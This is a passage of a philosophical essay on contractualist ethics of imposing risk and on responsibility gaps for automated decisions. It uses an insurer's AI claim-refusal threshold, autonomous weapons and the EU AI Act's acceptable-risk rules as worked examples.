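Scanlon originally rejected the *ex ante* version because it seemed to allow appalling rules. For example, a rule might select a tiny minority at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, without requiring their consent. The research might save so many lives that the rule improves everyone's prospects. Nobody who looks only at those prospects has a reason to reject the rule, yet forcing someone to undergo the experiments is plainly wrong.

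Frick answers with a decomposition test, which requires that if a policy involves several voluntary acts at different stages, each act be justifiable to each person when it is performed. Selecting the subject at random may pass, but performing the experiment fails, because by then the experimenter is harming a particular unwilling person to benefit others. Vaccine 2 passes because every child still has favourable odds when the nurse gives the injection.

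Steuwer applies the test to a wartime story that Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. Pilots at an Allied air base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would have stayed behind. This would have doubled the chance of survival each pilot had before the selection, but the base rejected the plan. Once the commanders had drawn lots, they would have had to order particular men to certain death.

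An insurer's policy also has two stages. The managers choose a threshold, and later an agent reads a file and refuses a claim. If the refusal must be justifiable to the claimant on the evidence available at that point, the insurer can probably defend refusing a claim that is very likely to be fraudulent. It will struggle to defend the refusals that A makes and B does not, because about two in three of those claims are honest. A human adjuster who refused one of these claims would have to justify doing so, and it would be strange if the company could escape that duty by using an AI agent instead. That is a reason to test the refusal even if, as the managers might point out, no person acts at the second stage.

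### Whether the complaint is about the chance or the harm

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example of an unexploded mine, which Suikkanen describes, is an argument for the *ex post* version. One hundred labourers are about to till a field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine. Only you can find and remove it, but the weather is bad and you would catch pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury, so on the *ex ante* version each has a complaint only one-tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay in bed.

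Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is the wrong answer. We know that one labourer will be injured. We don't know which one, but that has no moral importance, so his complaint should count in full. An honest claimant could make the same argument to the insurer, because the managers knew that thousands of people like her would actually be refused, rather than just face a 1% chance of refusal.

Frick replies by comparing the million children with a single child who chooses Vaccine 2 for herself and dies. She made a sensible choice and would have no complaint about it. Frick sees no reason why a child in the same position should have a complaint merely because many others took the same gamble. He suspects that the *ex post* version implicitly adds up complaints from different people, one from each possible outcome.

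Suikkanen notes that Michael Otsuka and Sune Holm have defended the *ex post* version against this argument. Its supporters can deny that the two cases are as different as Frick suggests. The child who gambles alone also suffers the whole harm if she dies, but beforehand we have good reason to think she won't. With a million children, we know that some will die, so somebody will have that complaint.

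The *ex post* version, however, gives implausible verdicts about everyday risks. It favours Vaccine 1, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg to prevent about 1,000 deaths. It would also, strictly applied, stop the insurer from checking for fraud at all. If the insurer paid all 20,000 fraudulent claims, each honest claimant would lose about $102, whereas a claimant whom the agents wrongly refuse loses $5,000. She therefore has the strongest complaint under any threshold that produces even one wrongful refusal. Fried (2012) generalises the objection in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that many of the contractualists' principles add up harms under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks.

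Suikkanen reports that Holm and James have each given a partial answer. Activities such as flying also save lives and prevent other serious burdens, so banning them would give some people complaints as serious as those of crash victims. This answer helps defend a hospital, because a patient who dies after an agent misses her heart attack has as strong a complaint as anyone could have about a false alarm. It helps defend the insurer only if unchecked fraud would seriously harm somebody, for instance by making the company unable to pay its customers.

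Steuwer also objects that the *ex post* version can make a policy's permissibility depend on who makes the decision. Suppose polluted water will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. The chance of at least one death is about 63% across the state's 40 million residents, but just over 1% among the roughly 450,000 residents of Santa Barbara County. The *ex post* version could therefore allow every small county to use the chemical but forbid the state to do so, although each resident would face the same risk either way. It is hard to say whom the state would wrong if no county would wrong anybody.

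### When losing a list changes the answer

Rüger admits that the argument about Ann is seductive, but he thinks contractualists should reject it. In his variation on Vaccine 3, doctors have tested every child and found exactly 1,000 for whom the vaccine cannot work, but because of a computer failure they cannot match the results to the children. The vaccine will fail the same children as before. But as far as anyone knows, each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them, so on Frick's view the vaccine becomes as acceptable as Vaccine 2. Rüger cannot see how losing the record of which children they are could make such a moral difference.

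In Rüger's second case, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 with thick glass and one with ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the thick boxes, which will permanently but mildly disfigure the 25 people inside, or at the ordinary box, which will kill its occupant. If you refuse to choose, everyone dies. When you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, the *ex ante* answer is to have the villain shoot the ordinary box. Rüger counts a disfigured life as 9.5, so each hostage has an expected value of 9.52 if the villain shoots the thick boxes and 9.62 if he shoots the ordinary one.

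This result depends on the number of hostages. If there are n thick boxes, each hostage can expect (10 + 9.5n)/(n + 1) if the villain shoots at the thick boxes and 10n/(n + 1) if he shoots at the ordinary box. The second figure is larger when n is above 20. With 19 thick boxes you should save the person in the ordinary box, and with 25 you should let that person die, although the worst that could happen to anyone is the same. Rüger says this is the kind of adding up that contractualism was meant to avoid. Frick calls it counting the numbers without aggregating, because a larger group matters only when it improves each member's own odds.

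Frick has a point, since every hostage would ask you to shoot the ordinary box. But they would agree only because they don't know which box they are in. One of them is already in the ordinary box and would object if they knew.

The two also disagree about whether to rescue a trapped miner. Rescuing him would use money that could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. On Frick's view, the trapped man has the strongest complaint because he faces almost certain death, while nobody else would lose more than two percentage points of safety. But he would still have the strongest complaint if there were a million other miners and the money would save 20,000 of them. Frick accepts that contractualism goes too far when the numbers are large enough, and would let concern for general well-being override it.

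Rüger replies that *ex post* contractualists could equally appeal to general well-being when their own theory favours Vaccine 1. He doubts that a theory is worth much if its supporters can set it aside whenever it gives an awkward answer. He also argues that *ex post* contractualism does not require abandoning the trapped miner in the smaller case, because the chance that at least two of the other miners will die is only about 60%.

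### Counting both the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions. In his view, once the outcome is known, people can object both to the full harm they suffered and to the risks they had to live under. If someone plays Russian roulette on another person and the gun doesn't fire, that person can still object to the risk. If it does fire, the victim can object both to being shot and to having faced the risk.

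A child who receives Vaccine 1 can therefore object to the paralysis and to a policy that made it certain. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 can object to death and to a much smaller risk of it. Suikkanen argues that if risks count for enough, the first child has the stronger objection overall, so we should choose Vaccine 2 even *ex post*.

We can use Rüger's numbers to work out how much risks would have to count. Death is a loss of 10 points and paralysis a loss of 2, so before we count risk, the objection of the child who dies is stronger by 8 points. The expected harm is 2 points under Vaccine 1 and 0.01 under Vaccine 2. If we give risk a weight of k, the paralysed child's objection is stronger when 2 + 2k > 10 + 0.01k. This requires k to be above about 4, so a risk would have to count for more than four times the harm we expect from it.

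That seems a lot, especially because the paralysed child's certain injury counts once as a harm and again as a risk. Suikkanen does not say how much a risk should count. He points out that some version of his view will match the right verdicts, whatever they turn out to be. This makes the view hard to refute, but the insurer's managers could not use it to choose between A and B until they had decided on a weight themselves.

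### Whether being unnamed weakens a claim

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the modern distinction between identified and statistical lives in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He observed that people would send many small donations to a six-year-old girl who needed an operation to live until Christmas, but would hardly react to news that without a sales tax, hospitals would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die. His observation describes how people behave and leaves open whether they are right to care less about the patients.

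A victim can be unnamed because nothing has yet settled who it will be, because there may turn out to be no victim, or because nobody has found out who it is. Philosophers give different reasons for thinking that these distinctions matter.

Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from ordinary ways of wronging someone, such as feeding them contaminated meat or ignoring their distress signal, and then asks whether people who don't give to charity can take comfort in the thought that no particular person is worse off as a result. Steuwer discusses a simplified version of one of Hare's cases. You can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and toss a coin that decides which of two other people you save. If you go north, there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, so neither person in the south can say you would have saved them.

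Each of them can still complain that you took away a 50% chance of living. Steuwer thinks these two complaints, together with a complaint about how unequally you divided the chances, could outweigh the complaint of the person in the north. Someone can therefore have a serious claim even if nobody could ever know that they would have benefited.

The insurer's claimants are in a stronger position. If the model scores each record the same way every time, there is a fact about whom B would have paid. Each of the 7,840 honest people whom only A refuses can then truthfully say that she would have been paid if the managers had chosen B, so the managers cannot take the comfort that Hare asks about.

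In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) considers the possibility that there is no victim. In one example, you must either fire a revolver once at a person in front of you, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Either choice has a one in six chance of killing one person, so many people would conclude that it makes no moral difference which you choose.

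Zameska disagrees, because contractualists owe justifications to actual people. If there is someone in the box, you could justify either choice, since you can spare only one of two people from the same danger. If the box is empty, firing the revolver puts a real person at risk without protecting anyone. So destroying the box is the only choice you can be sure is justifiable. Zameska calls a standpoint *definite* if we know some actual person occupies it, as with the person facing the revolver, and *indefinite* if we don't, as with the person who may be in the box.

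This gives contractualists a limited reason to favour identified victims, because we can be sure that they exist. But Zameska accepts that the argument seems to favour destroying the box even if it has a one in six chance of containing 100 people, and attributes this to contractualism's general ban on adding up harms. Readers who find this result incredible may think the argument is at fault instead.

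In any case, the distinction does not excuse the insurer. The managers are practically certain that their agents will refuse some honest claimants, so those claimants have a definite standpoint even though they are unnamed. Zameska observes that philosophers usually describe statistical deaths as certain to happen, which hides the uncertainty that could make them different from the deaths of identified people. The distinction would matter more for a rare software fault that might never affect anyone.

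### Victims whose fate is already settled

Steuwer thinks the important question is whether anything has already determined who the victim will be. He discusses a series of disasters based on Otsuka's examples. In each, a government must deal with a comet that threatens millions of people, and it has two options. Under one, a Florida man called Bob Johnson loses a leg. The other endangers 40 million Californians.

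In the first case, the government would release a dust cloud that is certain to kill one Californian with a particular genetic predisposition and is harmless to everyone else. No one knows who that person is, so a doctor would put each resident's chance of dying at 1 in 40 million. Steuwer thinks the person with the predisposition has a complaint against certain death, and that the government should therefore sacrifice Bob's leg. In the second case, a giant roulette wheel would pick one Californian to die, truly at random. Nobody faces more than a tiny chance of death when the government acts, so Steuwer thinks it may use the wheel.

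Steuwer imagines the president addressing the victim. A speech to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" addresses one existing person, even if the president cannot name that person. In the wheel case, a speech to "the Californian who is going to die from the measure" addresses nobody in particular when the president gives it. For Steuwer, contractualism requires a justification that we could give to each real person, so the gene matters even when nobody can name the person who has it.

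The victims in these cases are *doomed* if their fate is already settled and *luckless* if they had a real chance of escaping. Steuwer compares this to the philosopher John Broome's point about lotteries for a scarce good, that people who lose a fair draw have less to complain about than people who never had a chance of winning. The same distinction applies to a vaccine with rare fatal side effects. If a random mutation causes the side effects, the victims are luckless, but if an inherited gene causes them, giving the vaccine dooms the people who carry the gene.

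The argument about Ann also depends on whether the danger is truly random. If it is, Vaccine 2 would be in her interest even if she knew every fact about herself. If a gene determines who dies, she may favour the vaccine only because she doesn't know that she has the gene, and consent that depends on ignorance counts for less. Steuwer gives the example of a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. The doctor knows that the treatment will help one and harm the other, even if she doesn't know which patient has which disease. Her ignorance may make the treatment seem to offer both patients the same odds, but she would be deceiving herself if she treated their interests as the same.

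Steuwer argues that even if the laws of physics determine everything, not every victim is doomed, because a victim is doomed only if the facts about people and everyday objects settle the outcome. Those facts don't settle the next toss of a coin, even if the positions of all its particles do. He therefore classes most traffic deaths as luckless. He acknowledges a drawback of his view, which is that it would still allow the government to use the wheel to save Bob's leg if the wheel were going to kill ten Californians instead of one.

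### When half the errors fall on one claimant in a hundred

A model that always gives the same record the same score is more like the gene than the wheel, because its result isn't random. Luck may still decide whether a storm damages a policyholder's roof, but it doesn't affect how her claim is handled. Once the managers have fixed the model and the threshold, a policyholder whose file would score too high has no chance of payment, so she is paying for cover that can't help her.

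The average error rate can hide such people. Suppose 10,000 of the honest claimants have unusual records, perhaps because they move often or pay their builders in cash, and threshold A refuses half of them. If every claim is again for $5,000 and the savings from catching frauds are shared equally among all honest claimants, those with unusual records fare much worse than the rest.

| | Usual records | Unusual records | All honest claimants |
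|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 970,000 | 10,000 | 980,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 4,800 | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Chance of a wrongful refusal | About 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Expected loss per person | $25 | $2,500 | $50 |
| Saving per person from fraud checks | $92 | $92 | $92 |

The fraud checks benefit people with usual records, but each person with an unusual record can expect to lose about 27 times what she gains. Managers who looked only at the last column and concluded that the checks benefit every honest claimant would be making the same mistake as the doctor who treats Deborah and Eric as one average patient.

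Once the managers know about the group, the *ex ante* version no longer supports them. Suppose there are also 2,000 frauds with unusual records, and that a human adjuster can examine a claim for $100. Examining all 12,000 claims would cost $1.2 million, or a little over $1 for each honest claimant. If the adjusters paid half of the honest people whom the agents would have refused, the expected loss of each honest claimant with an unusual record would fall by $1,250. People with unusual records could reasonably reject a policy without this check, and nobody could reasonably reject the check over a cost of about a dollar. The *ex post* version leads to the same conclusion, since the check spares 2,500 people a loss of $5,000 each.

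On Suikkanen's combined view, claimants who still lose can have a stronger complaint if they faced extra risk as members of a more specific group. A claimant with an unusual record could object to both the lost payout and the 50% risk, while someone with a usual record who lost the same amount could object to the loss and a risk of only 0.5%. Simons's especially strict standard for concentrated risks also supports giving the first complaint more weight.

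Contractualists can also ask too much on behalf of a small group. Suppose that only one person had an unusual record, and that the only way to protect her was to change the system at a cost of $10 to every other honest claimant. None of them would lose nearly as much as she would, so a contractualist who refused to add up the costs would have to accept a total cost of $9.8 million to protect a payout of $5,000. Refusing to add up the costs seems right when Jones is in agony and the viewers would only miss some football, but wrong when everyone's loss is financial and a company could simply repay the person it harmed.

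Steuwer's view has the stranger consequence here that an insurer could weaken its victims' complaints by adding random noise to the scores, without reducing the number of wrongful refusals. If the model is completely consistent, the details of each record already settle which 5,000 people it will refuse, so the 50% risk is only an estimate and those people are doomed. Adding noise would make the victims luckless instead, and luckless victims have weaker complaints. Human adjusters whose moods varied from day to day would also have luckless victims, though they might make just as many mistakes as the model.

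The one practical benefit of randomness would be that a claimant whom the agents refused this year might succeed next year instead of failing every time. But reading the records correctly would be much better. This comparison suggests that a predetermined refusal matters most when someone could have discovered and changed it, and much less when the only alternative is to distribute the same harm at random.

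### Whether not looking is an excuse

The managers may say they knew only the 1% average, not that unusual records caused half of the errors. On the *ex ante* version, what they know affects what they may do, so ignorance seems to help them. Rüger's lost list raises the worry that a company could make a policy acceptable by deleting the information that shows whom it will harm.

Rüger quotes Frick's answer to this. Frick considers a vaccine that will fail some children whom doctors could identify only with a very expensive test. He thinks we may give it to everyone because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to learn about each child. This defends only people who have already done as much as anyone could fairly expect, so it does not protect managers who could have cheaply identified the people their policy would fail.

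To find the problem, the insurer might need to do little more than sort the results of a test it had already run. A test on 10,000 honest claims would include about 100 people with unusual records. The agents would refuse about 50 of them and about 50 of the other 9,900. Anyone who compared the two groups would see the problem at once. Finding it is harder if nobody knows which feature of the records to examine, because a search through hundreds of features will turn up some clusters by chance. But the managers could start with the files of the people the agents wrongly refused and look for what they have in common.

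Steuwer would not make the strength of a victim's complaint depend on the burden of the search. Contractualists ask whether a policy is *justifiable* to each person, which means imagining objections that nobody has raised, so he sees no reason to ignore an objection just because we cannot name the person who would make it. On his view, a claimant with an unusual record has the same complaint whether the managers found her group, failed to look for it, or searched carefully and missed it.

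These positions fit together better if we separate the claimant's complaint from the managers' blame. We have reason to blame the managers if they skipped an easy search, but not if they reasonably declined a burdensome one. Either way, their ignorance doesn't improve the claimant's chance of being paid. If her record was odd in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the managers can tell her that they did their best for her with everything they could fairly be expected to know. She can accept this and still point out that, from the day they fixed the model and the threshold, it was going to refuse her.

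## The view that some errors within a justified policy are nobody's fault

Many people would say that nobody is to blame when AI agents applying a defensible threshold refuse an honest claimant because of an oddity that no reasonable test would have found. Some philosophers find this alarming because they think we should hesitate to use a machine if nobody can be responsible for the harm it does. Others reply that we already accept blameless failures in bridges and medicines, and that the important question is how reliable such things have to be.

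### Machines that nobody fully controls

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If an ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case, because its behaviour comes partly from experiences that the manufacturer never saw and the operator cannot inspect. If it learns by trial and error, it has to make some errors to improve. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

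One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely but have taken much less care to avoid false alarms, which can cause great distress and expense. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. No diagnostic method is perfect, and the programmer has favored the less harmful kind of error. Having a human expert check every result would defeat the purpose of the program, which is meant for places without one.

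The programmer seems to have had plenty of control over the number of false alarms. Matthias replies to a similar point in a footnote about lifts. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a given lift will work, so he thinks such statistics cannot answer the question of responsibility. His reply is convincing when applied to a particular patient's false alarm. But if another setting would have halved the false alarms without missing any more cancers, we would blame the programmer for not using it.

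### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He considers three candidates for responsibility in the aircraft case.

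The designers might be responsible if they had been negligent. But they built the machine to learn and make its own choices, so they could not predict or control what it did. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft into action, as an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine what it attacks, and it is unfair to punish the officer for its choices.

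For Sparrow, the *machine* could be responsible only if we could punish it, which would require that it could suffer in a way that moved us. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier, so there would be no point in building it.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. His argument is a weaker excuse for someone who sets a threshold than it may seem. He stipulates that the bombing was not a mistake, whereas an insurer's wrongful refusals are mistakes of a kind its managers have measured. He also says that the people who send a weapon into battle assume responsibility if its makers have acknowledged that it may attack the wrong targets. By that reasoning, managers who read the test results and adopt threshold A have taken responsibility for its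 errors. AI agents that compare a score with a fixed number are much more like artillery than like Sparrow's aircraft.

### Why near-autonomy does not excuse the people who deploy a machine

Sparrow compares his machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to be responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from the same comparison. They accept that responsibility gaps can exist. When two ten-year-old boys murdered James Bulger, a British toddler, in 1993, nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But when Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks in central Africa, Kony and his lieutenants were plainly responsible for the killings.

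The comparison does not depend on Kony's evil aims. An adult who lets a learner take a car out alone is negligent and is responsible for any crash that results, even though there is nothing wrong with driving. The learner's being nearly competent does not excuse the adult, who knew that the learner was not yet fully competent. Simpson and Müller hold that the same is true of people who deploy a nearly autonomous robot.

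Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes a related argument about the responsibility of military commanders. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, murdered a family with the help of others in his platoon. The army had enlisted him despite a criminal record that should have disqualified him, and he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman blames the leaders who left him on duty, but does not think this makes Green any less guilty. If commanders can share the blame for a soldier who chose to do evil, it is hard to see why they should escape blame when the killer is a machine that cannot be guilty.

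### The bridge, the drug and the tolerance level

Simpson and Müller nevertheless think that machines create a different gap, in which somebody may be responsible for a harm but nobody is blameworthy. Their example is a bridge. Engineers cannot build a bridge that will survive everything, so someone has to decide what it must withstand. The requirements might be temperatures between −20°C and 50°C, earthquakes up to 5.0 on the Richter scale and vehicles of up to 5 tons, for 100 years. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*. Setting it means weighing the cost of building the bridge against its value, the expected losses from its failure and how those losses would be distributed among people.

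Suppose a bridge collapses and kills someone. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and the inspector probably is too. If someone drove an overweight truck across it, the driver is responsible. In general, when a system fails under conditions it was required to withstand, at least one of the engineer, the regulator and the user is responsible. But if the cause was a flood expected once in 300 years, and the money it would have cost to make the bridge survive it could do more good elsewhere, the death is tragic but may be nobody's fault.

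A threshold's errors are not much like that flood, because nobody causes the flood, whereas wrongful refusals are a regular and predicted product of the insurer's own system. Simpson and Müller's other example, the malaria drug mefloquine, is closer. Mefloquine makes some people hallucinate. Suppose it ought to do this to no more than 1 patient in 1,000. If a patient called Andy hallucinates, we cannot tell from his case alone whether the drug is as reliable as it should be. We also have to know how many other people took it and how many of them hallucinated.

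Even several cases may not show that a drug exceeds the permitted rate of hallucinations. A drug with exactly that rate would cause at least two cases among 1,000 patients about 26% of the time. Twenty cases among 10,000 patients would be much stronger evidence, since a drug with the permitted rate would cause at least that many less than 1% of the time.

The company that sells the drug is *responsible* for Andy's hallucinations, because it sells a product that it knows can cause serious harm. It may owe him compensation. But Simpson and Müller hold that if a system performs outside its tolerance level, nobody is *blameworthy* for the resulting harm, apart from anyone who created the conditions that exceeded it. They use "outside the tolerance level" to describe a failure that the system was not required to prevent, whereas we would normally say that a drug that harms only 1 patient in 1,000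 is working within tolerance. They reason that people cannot be to blame for not doing something they were not required to do.

Now suppose that the drug makes 3 patients in 1,000 hallucinate. Of 30 cases among 10,000 patients, the company would have an excuse for about 10 and be to blame for the other 20, but perhaps nobody could ever tell which group Andy was in. An insurer can often tell which group a claimant is in. Suppose that the right tolerance level is a wrongful refusal rate of 0.2% of honest claims, which threshold B achieves, but the managers adopt A. They are then to blame for refusing the 7,840 honest people whom only A refuses, but not for refusing the other 1,960. If an honest claimant's score is high enough for B to refuse her too, her loss is nobody's fault, but if her score were just below B's threshold, the managers would be at fault.

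This result depends entirely on whether 0.2% is the right limit. Simpson and Müller define the tolerance level as the reliability that morality requires, so it is true almost by definition that nobody is to blame for failing to exceed it. To defend themselves, the managers must therefore show that the limit they set was right, not just that the errors fell within it.

### Whether the new risks are fairly shared

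Some tolerance levels are strict, meaning that they require absolute reliability, so somebody is to blame for every failure unless they have an excuse. Simpson and Müller consider a powerful argument that armies using robots should have to meet a strict level. The robots protect one country's soldiers by taking their place, but they expose the other country's civilians to a new risk of death. Those civilians have not agreed to this risk and seem to gain nothing from it. The situation is like a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only the Toads have cars and the Moles and Badgers always walk. Someone, usually a Toad, would be to blame every time a car ran over a pedestrian.

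To examine the argument, they use policies based on an example by the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we expect 40 deaths without intervention.

| Policy | How it changes the risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | The risk falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
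| G | The risk disappears for 10 million people and falls to 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

F would save more lives than E, but it would do so by making a million people five times as likely to die as before. Lenman holds that anyone who imposes risks must take all reasonable precautions, and must aim them at the safety of each person affected. F fails that test, whereas G shares its benefits unequally but leaves nobody worse off than before. If H is possible, we should prefer it to G, because the expected number of deaths is the same and H treats everyone alike.

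Simpson and Müller argue that military robots could be like G. They compare the danger civilians would face from robots with the danger from a human army, not with the safety of peacetime. Villagers below a new dam face the risk that it will burst, but they benefit if floods used to be more dangerous than the dam is. On this reasoning, robots must put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. If both conditions are met, a robot that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants might be permissible, and nobody would be blameworthy for those deaths. +972 Magazine's sources gave a 10% error rate for Lavender, which would mean about 11 non-combatants for every 100 combatants.

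Civilians killed through the robots' errors would still have had a right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller borrow a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who says that someone *infringes* a right by acting against it and *violates* it only if the act is also wrong. They think the errors could infringe the civilians' right without violating it.

Simpson and Müller's comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the war would happen anyway. They acknowledge that robots might make governments readier to fight, but they treat this as a separate objection, when it also affects the comparison. Civilians in a country that nobody would otherwise have attacked are like villagers whose valley had never flooded before someone built the dam.

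We can apply the same conditions to an insurer. If its human adjusters used to refuse 1.5% of honest claims, threshold A, which refuses 1%, is an improvement, but if they refused 0.5%, only B is. A lower average is not enough, though, because the precautions must aim at the safety of each person. Suppose the adjusters wrongly refused 10% of honest claimants with unusual records, and the agents refuse 50%. For those claimants, the change resembles policy F, even if the overall rate has fallen.

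The requirement to keep risk as low as feasible is harder to apply to a threshold. Taken literally, it would forbid an insurer from refusing any claim and an army from building a robot that ever fires. It makes sense only as a requirement to use the best available model and reasonable checks, and someone must still decide how much fraud to accept to avoid refusing one honest claim.

### Whether people will get used to it

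Simpson and Müller answer two further objections. The first is that some people feel a special horror at the idea of being hunted by a machine, and might prefer a higher risk of death at human hands. If enough people feel this strongly, perhaps the tolerance level for robots should be strict after all. The second comes from Sparrow, who draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to suggest that killing in war must express a kind of respect between persons. If a machine cannot show that respect, the objection applies to any use of it, however reliable it is.

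Simpson and Müller's reply to both is that attitudes to technology change. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines until they became familiar. Whether an act is insulting also depends partly on convention, and hardly anyone now thinks that using artillery shows less respect for the enemy than fighting face to face. They expect that leaving some decisions to robots will stop seeming disrespectful as robots become part of ordinary life.

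This prediction may be right, but people also get used to things they should have kept resisting. The reply works best against a vague sense of horror. It works less well against a claimant who objects that a machine has treated her as a fraudster and no human has ever considered her case, because her complaint would make just as much sense if every insurer worked that way.

### Who may set the tolerance level

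If blame depends on the tolerance level, whoever sets that level has great power over the people the errors affect. Simpson and Müller think public authorities should set it, especially when those people cannot consent or cannot judge the risk. They argue that governments should test robots thoroughly before licensing them, as they do with drugs, and are blameworthy if they fail to regulate. If the legal standard turns out to be too lax, engineers who met it and could not have been expected to know this may not be at fault, and the responsibility then belongs to the public.

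Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, is the first to judge whether the system's remaining risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development, and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this, but VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the provider does, and that it may not market the system if the risk is unacceptable. The provider must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance.

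The Act does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptability through established principles, including the standard that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". That standard leaves room to consider cost, and a company that profits from a system has an interest in counting more risks as reasonable.

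Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy measures in its instructions for use. This helps outsiders only if the measures are the right ones. A provider could truthfully declare that the insurer's agents are 98.8% accurate at threshold A, and nobody could tell from that figure that 35% of the people they refuse are honest. If the insurer bought the agents and chose the threshold itself, the provider might also have judged the risk acceptable at a different threshold.

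These duties do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a law delaying them, is now in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

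A regulator could also take a more gradual approach. Suppose it lets an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, but requires a physician to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check only a weekly sample.

Loosening the review in stages limits the harm if the system turns out to be bad, but the first 500 patients are too few to establish a very low error rate. If the system made a serious mistake with 1 patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none among those 500. A perfect record at that point would be good evidence only that the rate was below about 6 in 1,000. Equally good evidence that it was below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 patients without a mistake. The difference may not matter much for acne cream, but it would for more dangerous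 drugs. Any such test is also reliable only if the error rate is stable enough, which is doubtful for systems that change after approval.

### Whether a responsibility gap could be a good thing

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* that there is at least one reason to welcome responsibility gaps, which nearly everyone in this debate treats as something to avoid. They imagine a government choosing whether human officials or an AI system will decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors, and each error would deprive someone of money they are owed. If the officials decide, the outcome is bad in a further way, because some of them will be responsible for wronging people. They may lose their jobs or suffer from guilt.

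Munch and colleagues think that doing wrong is bad for the officials even if nobody ever finds out. Suppose your daughter and a stranger are in hospital with equal injuries after a fight in which one attacked the other, who was defending herself. You would hope that your daughter was not the attacker, even if nobody would ever know. If doing wrong in itself makes a person's life go worse, then sparing the officials from this is a point in favour of the AI system.

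The best objection is that the wrongdoing may only move to someone else. We hold drunk drivers responsible for their crashes, even if they had lost control of the car, because they chose to drink. A government that adopts a system knowing its error rate seems responsible in a similar way. Munch and colleagues recognise this worry but set it aside, since their argument is about what follows if responsibility gaps exist. The worry is hard to set aside for a threshold. If the accepted errors are justified, an official who makes the same errors with due care has not acted wrongly either, so there is little guilt to spare anyone. If they are not justified, the person who set the threshold has done wrong many times over.

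They also consider the objection that officials would lose the credit for their correct decisions. They answer that avoiding wrongdoing may matter more than earning credit, and that even if the two matter equally, using a machine can still be better. Their example is a process that gets only 4 decisions in 10 right, but most real systems do far better. At the insurer's accuracy of 98.8%, human adjusters would be better off not deciding only if a wrong decision counted more than 80 times as much as a right one.

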